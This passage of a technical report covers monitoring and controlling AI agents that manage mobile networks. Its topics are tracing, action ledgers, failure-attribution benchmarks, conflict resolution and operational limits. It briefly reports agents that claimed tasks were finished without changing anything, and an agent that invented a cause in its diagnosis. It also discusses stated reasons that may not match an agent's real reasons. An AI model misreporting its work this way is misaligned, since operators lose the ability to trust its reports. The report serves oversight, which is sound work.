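Suppose a load-balancing agent asks a language model for a decision, then sends a command through a configuration service to a base station. Distributed tracing records the request as follows:

1. The agent creates a trace identifier, a long random number that no other request is likely to have.
2. It opens a span, a timed record of one piece of work. The span has its own identifier.
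3. For each smaller task, such as the call to the language model, the agent opens another span and stores the first span's identifier as its parent.
4. When the agent calls the configuration service, it puts the trace identifier and its current span's identifier in the message header. Engineers call this passing the context.
5. The service reads the header, opens a span with the same trace identifier and names the agent's span as the parent. It passes the context on in the same way.
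6. Every component sends its finished spans to a collector, which groups them by trace identifier and uses the parent links to build a tree.

The result might look like this:

| Span | Parent | Work | Start | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | agent handles high load on cell A | 0 ms | 900 ms |
| 2 | 1 | language model chooses an action | 20 ms | 600 ms |
| 3 | 1 | configuration service checks and sends the command | 650 ms | 230 ms |
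| 4 | 3 | base station applies the command | 700 ms | 150 ms |

The base station accounts for 150 of the configuration service's 230 milliseconds, so the service itself took 80. The parent links show that the service called the base station, even if the two machines' clocks are out of sync.

If a component drops the header, the next one starts a new trace, which splits the tree in two. DZone describes this happening between services that use different monitoring software.

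### The OpenTelemetry conventions for AI agents

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry and provides software to collect it. Its semantic conventions standardize the names and meanings of fields, so one vendor's tools can interpret another's records.

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* describe how to record the creation of a language-model agent and each call to it. A span for a call must name the operation and the model's provider. It must also include the agent's identifier, name and version, and the model requested, when these are available. Other fields record the model that answered, its settings and the amount of text processed. Recording the messages is optional. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) explains that newer conventions also cover planning, tool use and workflows, and can carry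 the trace context across tool calls made through the Model Context Protocol.

The conventions are still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists revisions that renamed the provider field, added the Model Context Protocol and split the span for calling an agent into two kinds. In June 2026 the project moved the AI conventions into their own repository. According to Wang, whose company sells software that exports this data, they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August.

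OpenTelemetry's guidance is for existing software to keep using its old field names by default, so two agents on the same network may record the same fact under different names. An investigator who searches for one name will then miss the other agent's record. Wang recommends locking the version in use and testing what each component sends. He also warns that a gateway, the point through which an organisation routes calls to models, cannot record planning or local tool use that never passes through it.

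The standard agent fields describe what the model does, so an operator has to add its own fields to record which cell's power changed, the old and new values, or how old the measurements were.

### Where a trace ends

A trace follows messages, but agents in a network often affect each other without sending any. When an energy-saving agent lowers cell B's power, the trace runs from the agent to the base station and ends when the base station confirms the change. Some phones then move to cell A. A few minutes later, a load balancer reads A's higher load and starts its own trace. The two traces have different identifiers and no link, although the first action caused the second.

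OpenTelemetry can attach the identifier of a sample trace to a metric, in a record called an exemplar. This works well for response times, because each slow request carries an identifier and contributes directly to the measurement. It does not help with A's load, because that load comes from phones that moved when a radio signal weakened, and the signal carries no trace identifier.

A span can also link to a span in another trace, but the load balancer could add that link only if it had already identified the energy-saving agent as responsible.

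### A shared ledger of changes

A ledger in which every agent records its changes, together with a map of what those changes can affect, connects the two traces. The ledger should also include changes made by people, since several of the outages described earlier began with maintenance or a configuration change. It should list planned outages and large public events as well, because they can affect the same indicators.

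Each entry must name the affected cells or services. The map is the graph of parameters and indicators from the discussion of couplings, with an expected delay added to each arrow. When indicator *K* moves at time *t*, an earlier change to parameter *p* at time *s* is a possible cause if

- the map has a path from *p* to *K*,
- the change affected the cell or service where *K* moved, and
- the delay *t* − *s* lies between the shortest and longest delay expected for that path.

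These conditions can shorten a search. Suppose 20 agents each make one change every ten seconds, spread evenly over 100 cells. In ten minutes they make 1,200 changes. If only seven cells can affect the indicator, 84 changes remain, and if a quarter of those involve a relevant parameter, 21 remain. The investigator can then use the causal methods described earlier to estimate how much each one contributed. For each likely cause, the investigator looks up the reading that prompted it and repeats the search from there.

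The clocks have to agree closely enough to put the entries in order. If each clock may be wrong by up to 50 milliseconds, two entries 80 milliseconds apart could have happened in either order, and the order is certain only if the gap is more than 100. That accuracy is enough for an rApp that acts once an hour, but perhaps not for several xApps that act many times a second. Entries should also include when the equipment applied a change, which may be later than the time of the command.

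The dependency map is the hardest part to build. Xing and Lin describe mapping dependencies between layers of an AI system as an open research problem, and call for causal tracing of whole groups of agents without specifying a method. If the arrow from the true cause is missing, a search that follows the map will not find that cause. Operators can look for such gaps by keeping a list of movements that no entry explains. If the same kind of change repeatedly precedes an unexplained movement, the map may lack an arrow between them.

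### What an action record contains

An entry in the ledger is an action record. The fields below are a proposal, not an existing standard:

| Field | Contents | Use in an investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Identifiers and time | record number, trace identifier, times of the command and the change | links the record to traces and logs |
| Agent and version | the individual agent, and the version of its rules, model and instructions | shows which copy acted and lets engineers repeat the decision |
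| Authority | the policy or request behind the action, and the agent's owner | shows who may stop or change the agent |
| Data seen and their age | each reading, its source and when it was measured | reveals missing or outdated measurements |
| Inference | what the agent took the readings to mean, and which readings support this | reveals misread indicators |
| Alternatives | other causes or actions it considered, and why it rejected them | shows what it overlooked |
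| Parameter before and after | both values, read back from the equipment | shows whether the change took effect |
| Affected cells or services | everything the map connects to the parameter | lets investigators find the record from an indicator |
| Expected effect | the size and direction of each expected movement, including side effects | gives the result something to fail against |
| Time to check | when the effect should be visible, and what was measured then | distinguishes a slow effect from a failed action |
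| How to undo | the old value and the conditions for restoring it | prevents a repair from overwriting a newer change |

The software around an agent should fill in as many fields of each record as it can, because it can copy readings and settings directly, while a language model may misreport them. In the router tests described earlier, some agents declared a task finished without having changed anything. The software should also save the record before the agent acts and add the result afterwards, so that there is still evidence if the agent crashes halfway.

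Interpretation logging records an agent's inferences separately from its data. In the earlier example, the diagnosis agent reported an accurate load of 80% and an invented cause, an evening event, in the same sentence. With separate fields, the load would link to a measurement but the cause would not, so a simple program could flag the cause as unsupported before the next agent read it.

What the inference field can contain depends on the type of agent. For a fixed-rule agent, the field holds the assumption its designers built into the rule, so the text is the same every time. A learned controller may produce only a score for each possible action, so the record has to keep its inputs, scores and model version. A language-model agent can write an explanation, which is easier to read but less reliable.

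The condition in the undo field prevents the Amazon Enactor's mistake of relying on an outdated check. If one agent lowers a cell's power from 40 to 37 dBm and another later lowers it to 35, restoring 40 would also remove the second agent's change. The undo instruction should therefore restore 40 only if the value is still 37.

### Reconstructing a chain of three actions

In the earlier example with cells A and B, three of the fixed-rule agents' actions could leave the records below. Before the first action, A's load was 70%, B's was 35%, and 1% of handovers failed.

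| Field | Record 1 | Record 2 | Record 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of change | 18:00 | 18:05 | 18:10 |
| Agent and version | energy saver 3.2 | load balancer 5.0 | handover tuner 2.4 |
| Authority | energy policy, radio team | load policy, traffic team | handover policy, mobility team |
| Data and age | B's load 35%, 60 s | A's load 80%, 60 s | 6% of handovers failed, 60 s |
| Inference | few customers near B | more customers near A | phones move too early |
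| Alternatives | none in its rule | none in its rule | none in its rule |
| Parameter before and after | B's power, 40 to 37 dBm | handover offset, 0 to 3 dB | wait before handover, 160 to 320 ms |
| Affected cells | A and B | A and B | A and B |
| Expected effect | B uses less energy | A's load falls below 75% | fewer than 5% of handovers fail |
| Time to check | 18:04 | 18:09 | 18:14 |
| Measured then | B uses 8% less energy; loads A 80%, B 25%; failures 2% | loads A 72%, B 33%; failures 6% | loads A 82%, B 23%; failures 3% |
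| How to undo | restore 40 dBm if still 37 | restore 0 dB if still 3 | restore 160 ms if still 320 |

All three actions achieved their expected effect, so a search for failed actions would find nothing. An investigator who wants to know why cell A is crowded can work backwards:

1. A's load rose from 72% at 18:09 to 82% at 18:14. The only change to the two cells in that time was the longer wait before handover, which keeps phones on A.
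2. The handover tuner made that change because 6% of handovers had failed. The rate had been 2% at 18:04, and only the load balancer's new offset came in between.
3. The load balancer acted because A's load was 80%. It had been 70% before the energy saver lowered B's power.
4. The energy saver acted on B's load of 35%, and no earlier record explains that reading. The chain starts there.

The records can also be used to test the load balancer's inference. The two loads total 105% at every check, so there is no sign of more customers. The first three steps would be weaker evidence if demand had risen at the same time, because the records show an order of events and a possible path but do not measure each effect.

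The investigator can also see which change to reverse first. Restoring B's power removes the original cause, and engineers can then undo the other two changes. Shortening the wait first would bring back the failed handovers, because B's signal would still be weak.

In the first record, the energy saver predicted only lower energy use, although the map connects B's power to A's load. If it had also predicted that A's load would rise by no more than two points, the check at 18:04 would have failed, which could have exposed the problem one minute before the load balancer acted.

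### How well people and software find the cause

Real records are longer, and the responsible step is often hard to find even when nothing is missing. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, measured this with Who&When, a set of 184 logs from 127 teams of language-model agents that had failed at research tasks. They looked for the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success. If *Z* is 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, a mistake by agent *i* at step *t* is decisive when

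*Z*(original run) = 1 and *Z*(run with that step corrected) = 0.

Three experts spent a combined 84 hours on the 184 logs, or just under half an hour per log. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first answers and settled these by discussion. The study used their agreed answers as the standard for judging software, so it has no separate measure of human accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using a language model to find the agent and step responsible for a failure. The model read the whole log at once, judged it step by step, or repeatedly chose which half contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

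*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 148 OpenTelemetry traces in which experts had marked 841 errors. A trace contained almost six errors on average, so finding one decisive mistake was not enough. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% when it had to give both the location and the type of error. Some traces were too long for the models to read in full.

Software for tracing failures to their source improved considerably in 2026. In *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model first draws a graph of how each step used earlier instructions and results. It then marks suspicious steps, traces their sources and effects, and assesses whether correcting each one would have let the task succeed. In one log, an agent retrieved a correct film ranking at step 12, a second agent overlooked a film in it at step 16, and the final count at step 19 was wrong.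 The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

The table compares its best results, obtained with the model GLM-5.2, with simpler methods:

| Logs | Method | Correct agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | best 2025 results of Zhang and colleagues | 53.5% | 14.2% | not compared |
| Who&When | GLM-5.2 reads the whole log | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
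| Who&When | GLM-5.2 repeatedly halves the log | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| Who&When | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | GLM-5.2 reads the whole log | 67.4% | 69.7% | 89.3% |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text logs | DeFA with GLM-5.2 | 85.4% | 80.3% | 95.3% |

The first row is not strictly comparable with the others, because Zhang and colleagues averaged results from tests with and without the task's correct answer given to the model. The graph helps most in finding the exact step. An engineer willing to read three steps on either side of the identified step would do almost as well with the simplest method.

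The scores on Who&When Pro need more caution. Its creators took successful runs, inserted one error into each and kept the runs that then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). This makes the true cause certain, but inserted errors can look out of place. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that a classifier that saw each step in isolation could identify the faulty one in 95% to 100% of runs from two of the agent systems. Deng and colleagues included both systems in their step score. An error's position can also reveal it, so *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) compares each method with guessing by position.

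The step that caused a failure is still hard to find in logs from more realistic teams. Of the Who&When logs, 126 come from automatically generated teams and 58 from Magentic-One, a carefully designed team whose logs are much longer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports results for seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and counts an answer as correct if it is the decisive step or one of the three steps before it. Accuracy was 54% to 74% on the generated teams but 21% to 33% on Magentic-One. Deng and colleagues pooled the two groups, so their average could hide a similar gap.

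Better use of the trace also helps. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a system that investigates a trace in several sessions and checks its own claims. With GPT-5.6 Sol on the larger part of TRAIL, it beat the best existing method by 19 percentage points for location and type combined, a gain larger than the 2025 score itself. It cost two to three times as much. In a separate test of whether agents had met their requirements, removing access to the trace lowered the system's F1 score, which penalises both missed and false findings, by 0.15, the largest drop from any change to the system.

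Agents can also investigate failures in their own team. In *POIROT* (2026), researchers inserted a fault into a team of trading agents, then had the agents vote on which of them had caused the failure. Across three models, the vote was right in 48% to 67% of 102 trials, compared with 33% to 54% for a single model. In one variant the agents followed one another's votes, so an operator would want them to judge separately first.

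*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) attributes the low scores to the assumption that each failure has a single true cause, not to weak models. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Deng and colleagues raised the scores without changing the assumption. But the objection matters for cascades. In the earlier example of late corrections, two agents acted at the same moment, and removing either one would have prevented the growing swings, so both were decisive. The definition used by Zhang and colleagues cannot describe this case, because it assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step.

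None of these tests involves a network. Their logs contain the messages through which an error spread, but a radio network's logs omit that link. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well software would trace a chain through cell loads and signal strengths, though a ledger and a dependency map would at least supply the missing links. For now, an operator could use such software to suggest where an engineer should look first, but should not let it assign blame.

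### Volume and sampling

Suppose 20 agents each make two decisions a second for each of 1,000 cells. At one kilobyte per decision, their records would fill about 3.5 terabytes a day. If only one decision in 100 changes a setting, recording only the changes would take about 35 gigabytes a day. The operator would then have no record of decisions not to act, which may matter if an agent should have stepped in. To limit that loss, the operator can keep a count of those decisions and store the full records for a few days.

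Many tracing systems save space by keeping a random sample of traces. This works for a single request because the system keeps or discards all its spans together. But a chain that runs through the network consists of several traces. If the system keeps 1% of traces independently, the chance of keeping all the traces in a chain of three is one in a million. Operators should therefore keep every record of a change and sample only the rest. OpenTelemetry's conventions make this possible for language-model agents because they specify that software should record the type of operation when a span begins, so the system can use it to decide whether to keep the span.

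More data can also make the search harder. CNCF (2025), the foundation that hosts OpenTelemetry, describes a talk that warned that additional telemetry can give "the illusion of control". An action record connects a reading to a decision, which more metrics would not do.

### Private data and several vendors

The text that a language-model agent reads may include customers' names, locations or complaints. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* gave privacy as one reason for letting operators turn off the recording of prompts and answers, and the current version makes recording them optional. An operator that doesn't record them may also lose the agent's inference, unless the action record stores it separately. An inference such as "A's load is 80%, probably because of higher demand" contains no personal data. Wang advises deciding in advance which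 content to keep, how long to keep it and who may read it.

A company can require its own agents to use one ledger, but it cannot impose that ledger on other companies. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems governed by one organisation from federated systems, in which several organisations accept common rules and none controls the whole. A mobile operator and its cloud provider form a federated system. They could agree to exchange a short record with the time, the affected service, the type of change and a contact, while keeping inferences and alternatives private. This would show that a failover came just before a rise in load, but not why the provider's agent started it.

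### A ledger that survives the outage

A ledger that depends on the failing network can become unavailable when engineers need it, as monitoring did in several outages described earlier. A central ledger can also cause a new failure if agents must wait for it to accept their records before acting, because a fault in the ledger then stops every agent, including those that could repair it. Similarly, Amazon's customers could not start new virtual servers in October 2025 because a routine check relied on a database that had failed.

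Each agent can save its records to local storage first and send them to a ledger when a connection is available. If every agent numbers its records in sequence, a jump from 41 to 43 shows that record 42 is missing. Copies should also go to a machine outside the agent's control, because restarting or replacing the agent could erase its local storage.

Agents need to report even when nothing has changed. OpenTelemetry (2026) points out that an empty dashboard may mean that nothing happened or that the system stopped reporting. If an agent sends "no changes" once a minute, engineers can tell which is the case.

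### When the stated reason is not the real one

Tracing cannot show whether a language-model agent's explanation of an action matches what caused the action. Spans record the calls around a model, but, as Wang notes, they do not reveal its private reasoning.

For a fixed-rule agent, engineers can run the recorded version of the rule on the recorded data and see whether it produces the same action. The same check works for a learned controller if its choices involve no randomness. It is less reliable for a language model, which may answer differently each time and may have been replaced by its provider since the incident. OpenTelemetry has fields for the model that answered and for the seed, a number that makes repeated answers more likely to match. Recording these helps but does not guarantee the same result.

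Engineers can test an agent's stated reason by changing the data it refers to. Suppose a load-balancing agent writes that it moved phones because cell A's load was 80%. Engineers can rerun the decision 20 times with the load at 80% and 20 times with it at 60%, leaving everything else unchanged and sending no commands to the network. If the agent moves phones 18 times in the first set and twice in the second, the load clearly mattered. If it moves them 18 times in the first set and 17 in the second, something else probably drove the decision, and engineers have to check the other data the agent read.

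## Preventing conflicts and limiting their spread

Good records help engineers explain a cascading failure, but only after customers have lost service. An operator can act earlier by testing applications before installing them and by settling disagreements between agents while the network runs. It can also limit what each agent may do, which helps even when nobody has noticed a conflict.

### Testing applications in a sandbox

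PACIFISTA, a testing tool that Brach del Prever and colleagues presented in 2024, tests applications for conflicts in a sandbox, an isolated test network. It runs each application alone under several conditions, such as few or many users and weak or strong signals, and records the settings each one applies and the resulting indicators. It then compares the recordings of applications that share a parameter or an indicator. If the recordings differ by more than a set threshold, PACIFISTA blocks or removes one of the applications.

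Cinemre and colleagues list three measures behind the severity scores: the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the area between two cumulative distributions, and the chi-square test, which compares how often each value occurs. The area can show the size of a disagreement much better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. Suppose one xApp always gives video traffic 10 resource blocks, a second always gives it 11 and a third always gives it 40. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the first xApp and either of the others is 1, because the distributions don't overlap, but the area is 1 block for the second xApp and 30 for the third.

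The threshold is hard to set. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agentic AI for Intent-Driven and Conflict-Aware rApp Policy Orchestration in Open RAN*, adapted PACIFISTA's test to a simulated network with 17 xApps. In ten cases, an operator wanted to add services without harming existing ones. With a threshold of 0.25, every running service met its targets in six cases, but no new service was added successfully. With a threshold of 0.50, every running service met its targets in only one case, and one new service was added successfully. The researchers ran their adaptation once, so the result is weak evidence against the original tool.

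Recording each application alone means that 17 xApps need only 17 recordings for each condition, while testing every possible combination would take 131,071. However, the recordings do not capture how agents react to each other. The sandbox also misses conflicts that arise only under conditions it does not reproduce, or through an indicator that nobody recorded.

### Finding hidden dependencies with graph neural networks

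Some arrows in the graph of agents, parameters and indicators may be missing because nobody knows about them. A graph neural network is a learned model that can suggest where they belong. It describes each point in the graph with a list of numbers, *h*, and updates the list by combining it with the average of its neighbours' lists:

*h*ᵥ′ = *f*(*W* · [*h*ᵥ, average of *h*ᵤ over the neighbours *u* of *v*]).

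The model learns the weights *W* from graphs whose arrows are known, and *f* is a fixed function. After two updates, each list contains information from points two arrows away. The model compares the lists of a parameter and an indicator to estimate the probability of an arrow from the parameter to the indicator. For example, if power affects a neighbour's load in 50 pairs of cells, the model may predict the same arrow for a similar pair in which nobody has recorded it.

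According to *Twin-Fidelity-Aware Resolution of Direct xApp Conflicts in Open RAN*, researchers have used GraphSAGE, a graph neural network, to reconstruct conflict graphs. A later method, GRAPHICA, predicts direct, indirect and implicit conflicts and identifies the xApps that cause them. It also works with data in which some kinds of conflict are rare. Accuracy is a misleading measure for rare events. If 10 of 1,000 pairs of agents conflict, a model that always predicts "no conflict" is right 99% of the time but finds none of the conflicts.

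Training also needs many labelled conflicts, which are rarely available from real networks, so Wadud and colleagues generated artificial ones for an earlier conflict detector. A model trained this way may learn the generator's rules but miss an influence that its designers did not anticipate, such as the server temperature in the incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe. A suggested arrow is best treated as a hypothesis that engineers can test by changing the parameter and checking whether the indicator moves.

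### Digital twins of uncertain accuracy

A digital twin, a simulated copy of the network, can predict the effects of an action moments before an agent takes it. These predictions are useful only while the twin matches the network. The July 2026 study that describes GRAPHICA also tests a way to detect when it no longer does.

In its example, an energy-saving xApp requests a transmission power of 10 dBm for a cell, or 0.01 watts, while a coverage xApp requests 46 dBm, or about 40 watts. A control program chooses one of 21 levels in this range. It scores each level by

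*U* = *T* − *wP*,

where *T* is the total throughput of seven neighbouring cells in Mbit/s, *P* is the power in watts, and *w* is the price the operator puts on energy. At *w* = 0.1, 40 watts cost as much as 4 Mbit/s. The program repeats four steps:

1. The twin predicts *U* for all 21 levels.
2. If the twin has been accurate, the program applies the level with the best prediction. Otherwise, it applies the level with the best result measured so far.
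3. It measures the actual *U* and calculates the prediction error, *e*.
4. It updates the average error, *ε*ₜ = 0.7*ε*ₜ₋₁ + 0.3*e*ₜ, and trusts the twin while this average is below 1.

If the twin suddenly starts being wrong by 2 in every interval, the program stops relying on it after two intervals. The program takes seven intervals to detect an error of 1.1 and never detects a steady error of 0.9.

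The researchers introduced errors into the twin by giving it a false value for the neighbouring cells' power. With an error of 10 dB and *w* = 0.1, a program that always followed the twin scored 11.19 below the best possible result, with a total throughput of about 53 Mbit/s. The program that monitored the twin's accuracy scored 0.55 below the best possible result, with about 64 Mbit/s. Across all the energy prices and errors tested, always following the twin did worse on average than ignoring it and always choosing the lowest power.

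The test conditions favoured the new method. The twin and the "live" network were the same simulator, so the twin had only one kind of error. It was perfectly accurate for the first ten intervals, which gave the program time to find a good fallback. The researchers also chose the threshold of 1 using the same runs they used to judge the method. The program never discards its stored best result, so in a real network that result could come from traffic conditions that no longer exist. The method covers only agents that set the same parameter.

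### Fixed priority

The simplest way to resolve a conflict at run time uses only the competing requests and a ranking of the agents. The software accepts the request from the higher-ranked agent and drops the other.

Wadud and colleagues tested this in their simulation of 13 base stations, with the coverage xApp ranked above the energy-saving xApp. Throughput rose to 76.80 Mbit/s, about 12% more than without conflict management. In one run, the software overruled the energy-saving xApp in all 400 conflicts, even when the signal was strong enough to allow lower power.

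Ranking the agents resolves only the conflicts that the software detects. The software can easily detect two requests for the same parameter, but if the agents set different parameters, someone first has to list which parameters affect each other. A fixed ranking also cannot adapt when the lower-ranked agent has the more urgent task.

### Triage based on confidence

Wadud and colleagues' own method uses the competing requests, the weakest current signal and a record of past prediction errors. It assumes that changing the power by 1 dB changes the signal by 1 dB. In 180 earlier predictions, about 95% of the errors were no larger than 3.36 dB, so it adds this margin on either side of each prediction. With a minimum signal of −95 dBm, it handles a request for 1 dB more power and another for 1 dB less as follows:

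| Current signal | Predicted range | Decision | Changes sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| −90 dBm | −93.36 to −86.64 | tolerate the conflict | +1 dB and −1 dB |
| −95 dBm | −98.36 to −91.64 | wait for another reading | +1 dB |
| −102 dBm | −105.36 to −98.64 | block the power cut | +1 dB |

The method can wait for two control cycles, or one second. After that, it permits as much of the power cut as the safety margin allows. At −92.5 dBm, this would be 0.14 dB of the requested 1 dB.

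Throughput was about 4% higher than under fixed priority, and energy use about 0.7% lower. The signal was too weak at 58.2% of decision points, compared with 78.5% under fixed priority. The decision rule never allows more power than fixed priority would in the same situation, so it does not fully explain the stronger signal. Differences in how the runs developed may account for some of the improvement.

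The headline claim of 30% fewer interventions depends on not counting waiting as an intervention. In a run with 400 conflicts, the method intervened in 280, waited in 101 and tolerated 19. But waiting also holds back the power cut, so the network receives the same command as under fixed priority. If waiting counts as an intervention, the reduction is less than 5%.

The statistical guarantee is also weaker than it sounds. It limits wrongly tolerated conflicts to 5% of all conflicts, but the method tolerated only 4.8% of conflicts, so the guarantee would hold even if all of those decisions had been wrong. None of the tolerated conflicts was followed by a weak signal. The guarantee also assumes that future errors resemble past ones, which is least likely during a cascade. The test covered only one direct conflict between two xApps. Each new pair of parameter and indicator needs its own prediction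 model.

### Scheduling and bargaining

A scheduler avoids some conflicts by deciding which agents may act at a given time. Cinemre and colleagues trained one for their power and block controllers. Once a second, it received the average user speed and the amount of traffic, and it learned by trial and error which controllers to activate to maximise the total data transmitted.

With only the two trained controllers to choose from, the scheduler did better than leaving both on but worse than using either one alone. It could have kept the better controller on throughout, so it had apparently not learned the best policy. The best results came when the scheduler could also choose simple alternatives that divided power or blocks equally.

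The scheduler can miss conflicts with any agent it does not control. It can also miss conflicts over time, because in the first version a controller's last setting remained in force after the scheduler switched that controller off. The scheduler's only goal was to maximize total data, so it could leave a user with a poor connection unprotected.

Bargaining methods keep both agents active and look for a compromise. They need a prediction of how well each possible setting would serve each agent. Nash's rule chooses the setting with the highest product of the agents' benefits. In this invented example, the benefits run from 0 to 10:

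| Power | Benefit for energy saving | Benefit for coverage | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | 10 | 1 | 11 | 10 |
| medium | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 |
| high | 1 | 8 | 9 | 8 |

Maximizing the sum would leave coverage with almost nothing, while maximizing the product selects medium power. QACM, another method from Wadud and colleagues, also accounts for each agent's minimum requirement and is designed to satisfy as many agents as possible.

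The July 2026 study of digital twins included its own version of QACM, whose requirements were a minimum throughput and a maximum power. This version met both requirements every time, while the program that monitored the twin met 74% of them on average. However, the QACM version always chose low power and missed settings that balanced throughput and energy better. The result of bargaining depends heavily on the requirements the operator sets, and the compromise can still harm any agent or customer left out of the calculation.

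### Orchestration by language models

Li and colleagues used two language-model agents to choose which xApps should serve an operator's requests. The first agent reads the requests, their performance targets, a catalogue of xApps and the current state of the network. It looks for overlapping parameters or indicators, then decides which requests to accept and which xApps to assign. Fixed-rule software installs the chosen xApps and measures the result over two minutes. If a service misses its target, the second agent looks for the cause and the first agent tries again, up to ten attempts in total.

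The simulated network had 300 users, and the ten cases contained 29 new requests, six of them deliberately impossible. Each set-up ran five times:

| Language model | Second agent | Cases with all targets met | New requests served |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | yes | 9.0 of 10 | 15.4 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | no | 8.4 of 10 | 14.2 |
| Qwen 72B | yes | 7.8 of 10 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 72B | no | 5.2 of 10 | 3.2 |

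Diagnosis clearly helped the weaker model, but the difference for GPT-OSS is small enough to be due to chance. A screening test adapted from Sharma and colleagues' causal analysis met the targets in seven cases but served no new requests. The comparison is uneven because the language-model agents could learn from failed attempts, while the screening tests had only one try.

Those failed attempts are also the main drawback, because the agents can confirm an implicit conflict only after deployment, when customers may already have worse service. With GPT-OSS, the agents averaged a little over one failed deployment per case. Using all ten attempts would take at least 20 minutes. In a small test on a real radio cell with two 5G devices, the agents needed three attempts before rejecting a request that did not work alongside an existing service.

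This method suits decisions about which applications to install. It is much too slow to resolve a conflict between two xApps that act several times a second, and it checks only the indicators that have targets.

### Limits that need no detection

All of these methods require someone to recognise a conflict or predict its effect. Simpler limits work without that knowledge because each interrupts a particular way that failures grow or persist.

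| Limit | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Lock on a parameter | agents overwriting each other's settings | agents use different parameters to move the same indicator |
| Waiting period | repeated corrections based on old readings | overload keeps growing during the wait |
| Cap on removed capacity | load moving to fewer and fewer nodes | faulty nodes keep receiving traffic |
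| Circuit breaker | retries that prolong an overload | new requests alone exceed capacity |
| Staged change | one faulty change reaching the whole network | the fault appears late or only at full scale |
| Rollback | lasting harm from a known change | other agents have already reacted |
| Human approval | rare, high-risk actions | the chain moves faster than the reviewer |

An agent must hold the lock on a parameter before changing it. An expiry time prevents a crashed agent from holding the lock forever, but a slow agent may then act after its lock has expired. Numbering the locks in order solves this problem. If agent A receives lock 33 and stalls, agent B may receive lock 34 and make its change. When A sends its command with number 33, the equipment rejects it because it has already accepted 34. At Amazon, a delayed Enactor held a valid lock and still installed an outdated plan, so the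 equipment should also check the plan's version.

**Waiting periods.** In the earlier example of late corrections, two agents each corrected 60% of the same gap using readings one step old, and the swings grew. If both act only every second step, each reading includes the effect of their previous correction, and an error of 10 becomes −2, 0.4 and −0.08. Waiting can also shorten chains of triggered actions. If five agents each respond to one in five actions, each action triggers one more on average and the chain may never end. If half the indicators recover before the waiting period ends, the average falls to 0.5 and the expected chain is two actions long.

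**Caps on removed capacity.** Limiting how many nodes agents can remove from service can prevent them from overloading the rest. Suppose three of ten nodes fail their health checks while all ten run at 85% of capacity. Removing all three would push the load on the other seven to 121% of capacity. A cap of one removed node keeps nine in service at 94%. If the health checks were right, two of those nine are faulty and about 22% of requests fail, which is still better than losing the whole service. If the checks were wrong, customers are unaffected. All agents that can remove capacity must share one cap, because ten agents that may each remove 10% could together remove everything.

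A **circuit breaker** is a rule that stops a client program from sending requests to a failing service. For example, the client might stop for 30 seconds after half of its last 20 requests have failed, then send one trial request and resume only if that succeeds. In the simulation by Alvaro and colleagues, where retries could quadruple the load on a server, a circuit breaker would have given the server time to clear its queue. If many clients stop at the same moment, they should resume at random times to avoid causing a new surge. An operator can similarly suspend an agent after it makes an unusual number of changes.

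**Staged changes.** An operator can try a change on one server, then on ten, and continue only if performance stays normal. A change that works at a small scale can still fail at a larger one. Restarting one of ten busy servers for an update may be harmless, while restarting three at once can overload the rest. Each stage must also last long enough for delayed faults to appear, as Azure's outage of 29 October 2025 showed.

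### Waiting when a repair is urgent

Every limit that slows harmful actions can also slow useful ones. If 20 cells need repair and the whole network has to wait five minutes after each change, the last repair starts 95 minutes after the first.

Most of this delay is avoidable, because a waiting period needs to cover only the cells and indicators that a change can affect. If the 20 cells are far apart, all the repairs can start at once. Some delay is justified if they are neighbours, because their repairs can interfere with each other.

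Operators could also let actions that restore capacity bypass the rate limits, but these actions can cause overload too. When Amazon's database recovered in October 2025, the rush to renew leases on physical machines led to congestive collapse. A higher rate limit for repairs is therefore safer than no limit. Engineers need a way to override the limits in an emergency, with a record of who used it.

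### When rollback causes new failures

To reverse an action, software needs the old setting and a procedure for restoring it. Belter and Głąbowski point out that some actions cannot simply be undone. If an agent moves a service to another data centre, for instance, returning it requires a second move with its own risks. They recommend classifying each action as reversible or irreversible before an agent takes it, and preparing a compensating action for each irreversible one.

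Reversing a change can set off new reactions, because other agents respond to a rollback as they would to any other change. A rollback can also remove protection the system depends on. For example, an operator who reverses a software update by restarting all the cache servers at once also empties them. In the earlier example from Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, losing the cache sent the database ten times the load it could handle.

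This risk is a reason to apply the usual limits to rollbacks. The operator can restart the cache servers in stages and pause agents that react to the servers' load. It should also check that the old version still works with everything that has changed since, including the data. Leaving a harmful change in place to avoid this risk would often be worse than rolling it back.

### Approval at machine speed

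An xApp acts too fast for a person to review each change, but people can approve limits on what an agent does. An engineer might allow an energy-saving agent to lower power by up to 3 dB in 20 named cells until 6 a.m. The agent needs no further permission within those limits, and software blocks any change outside them.

An approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it. For example, an engineer might approve a power cut at 18:00 because traffic is low, but the evening rush may have started by 18:10, when the agent applies it. The approval should state the conditions it depends on, and software should recheck them immediately before the change.

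### Central and distributed coordination

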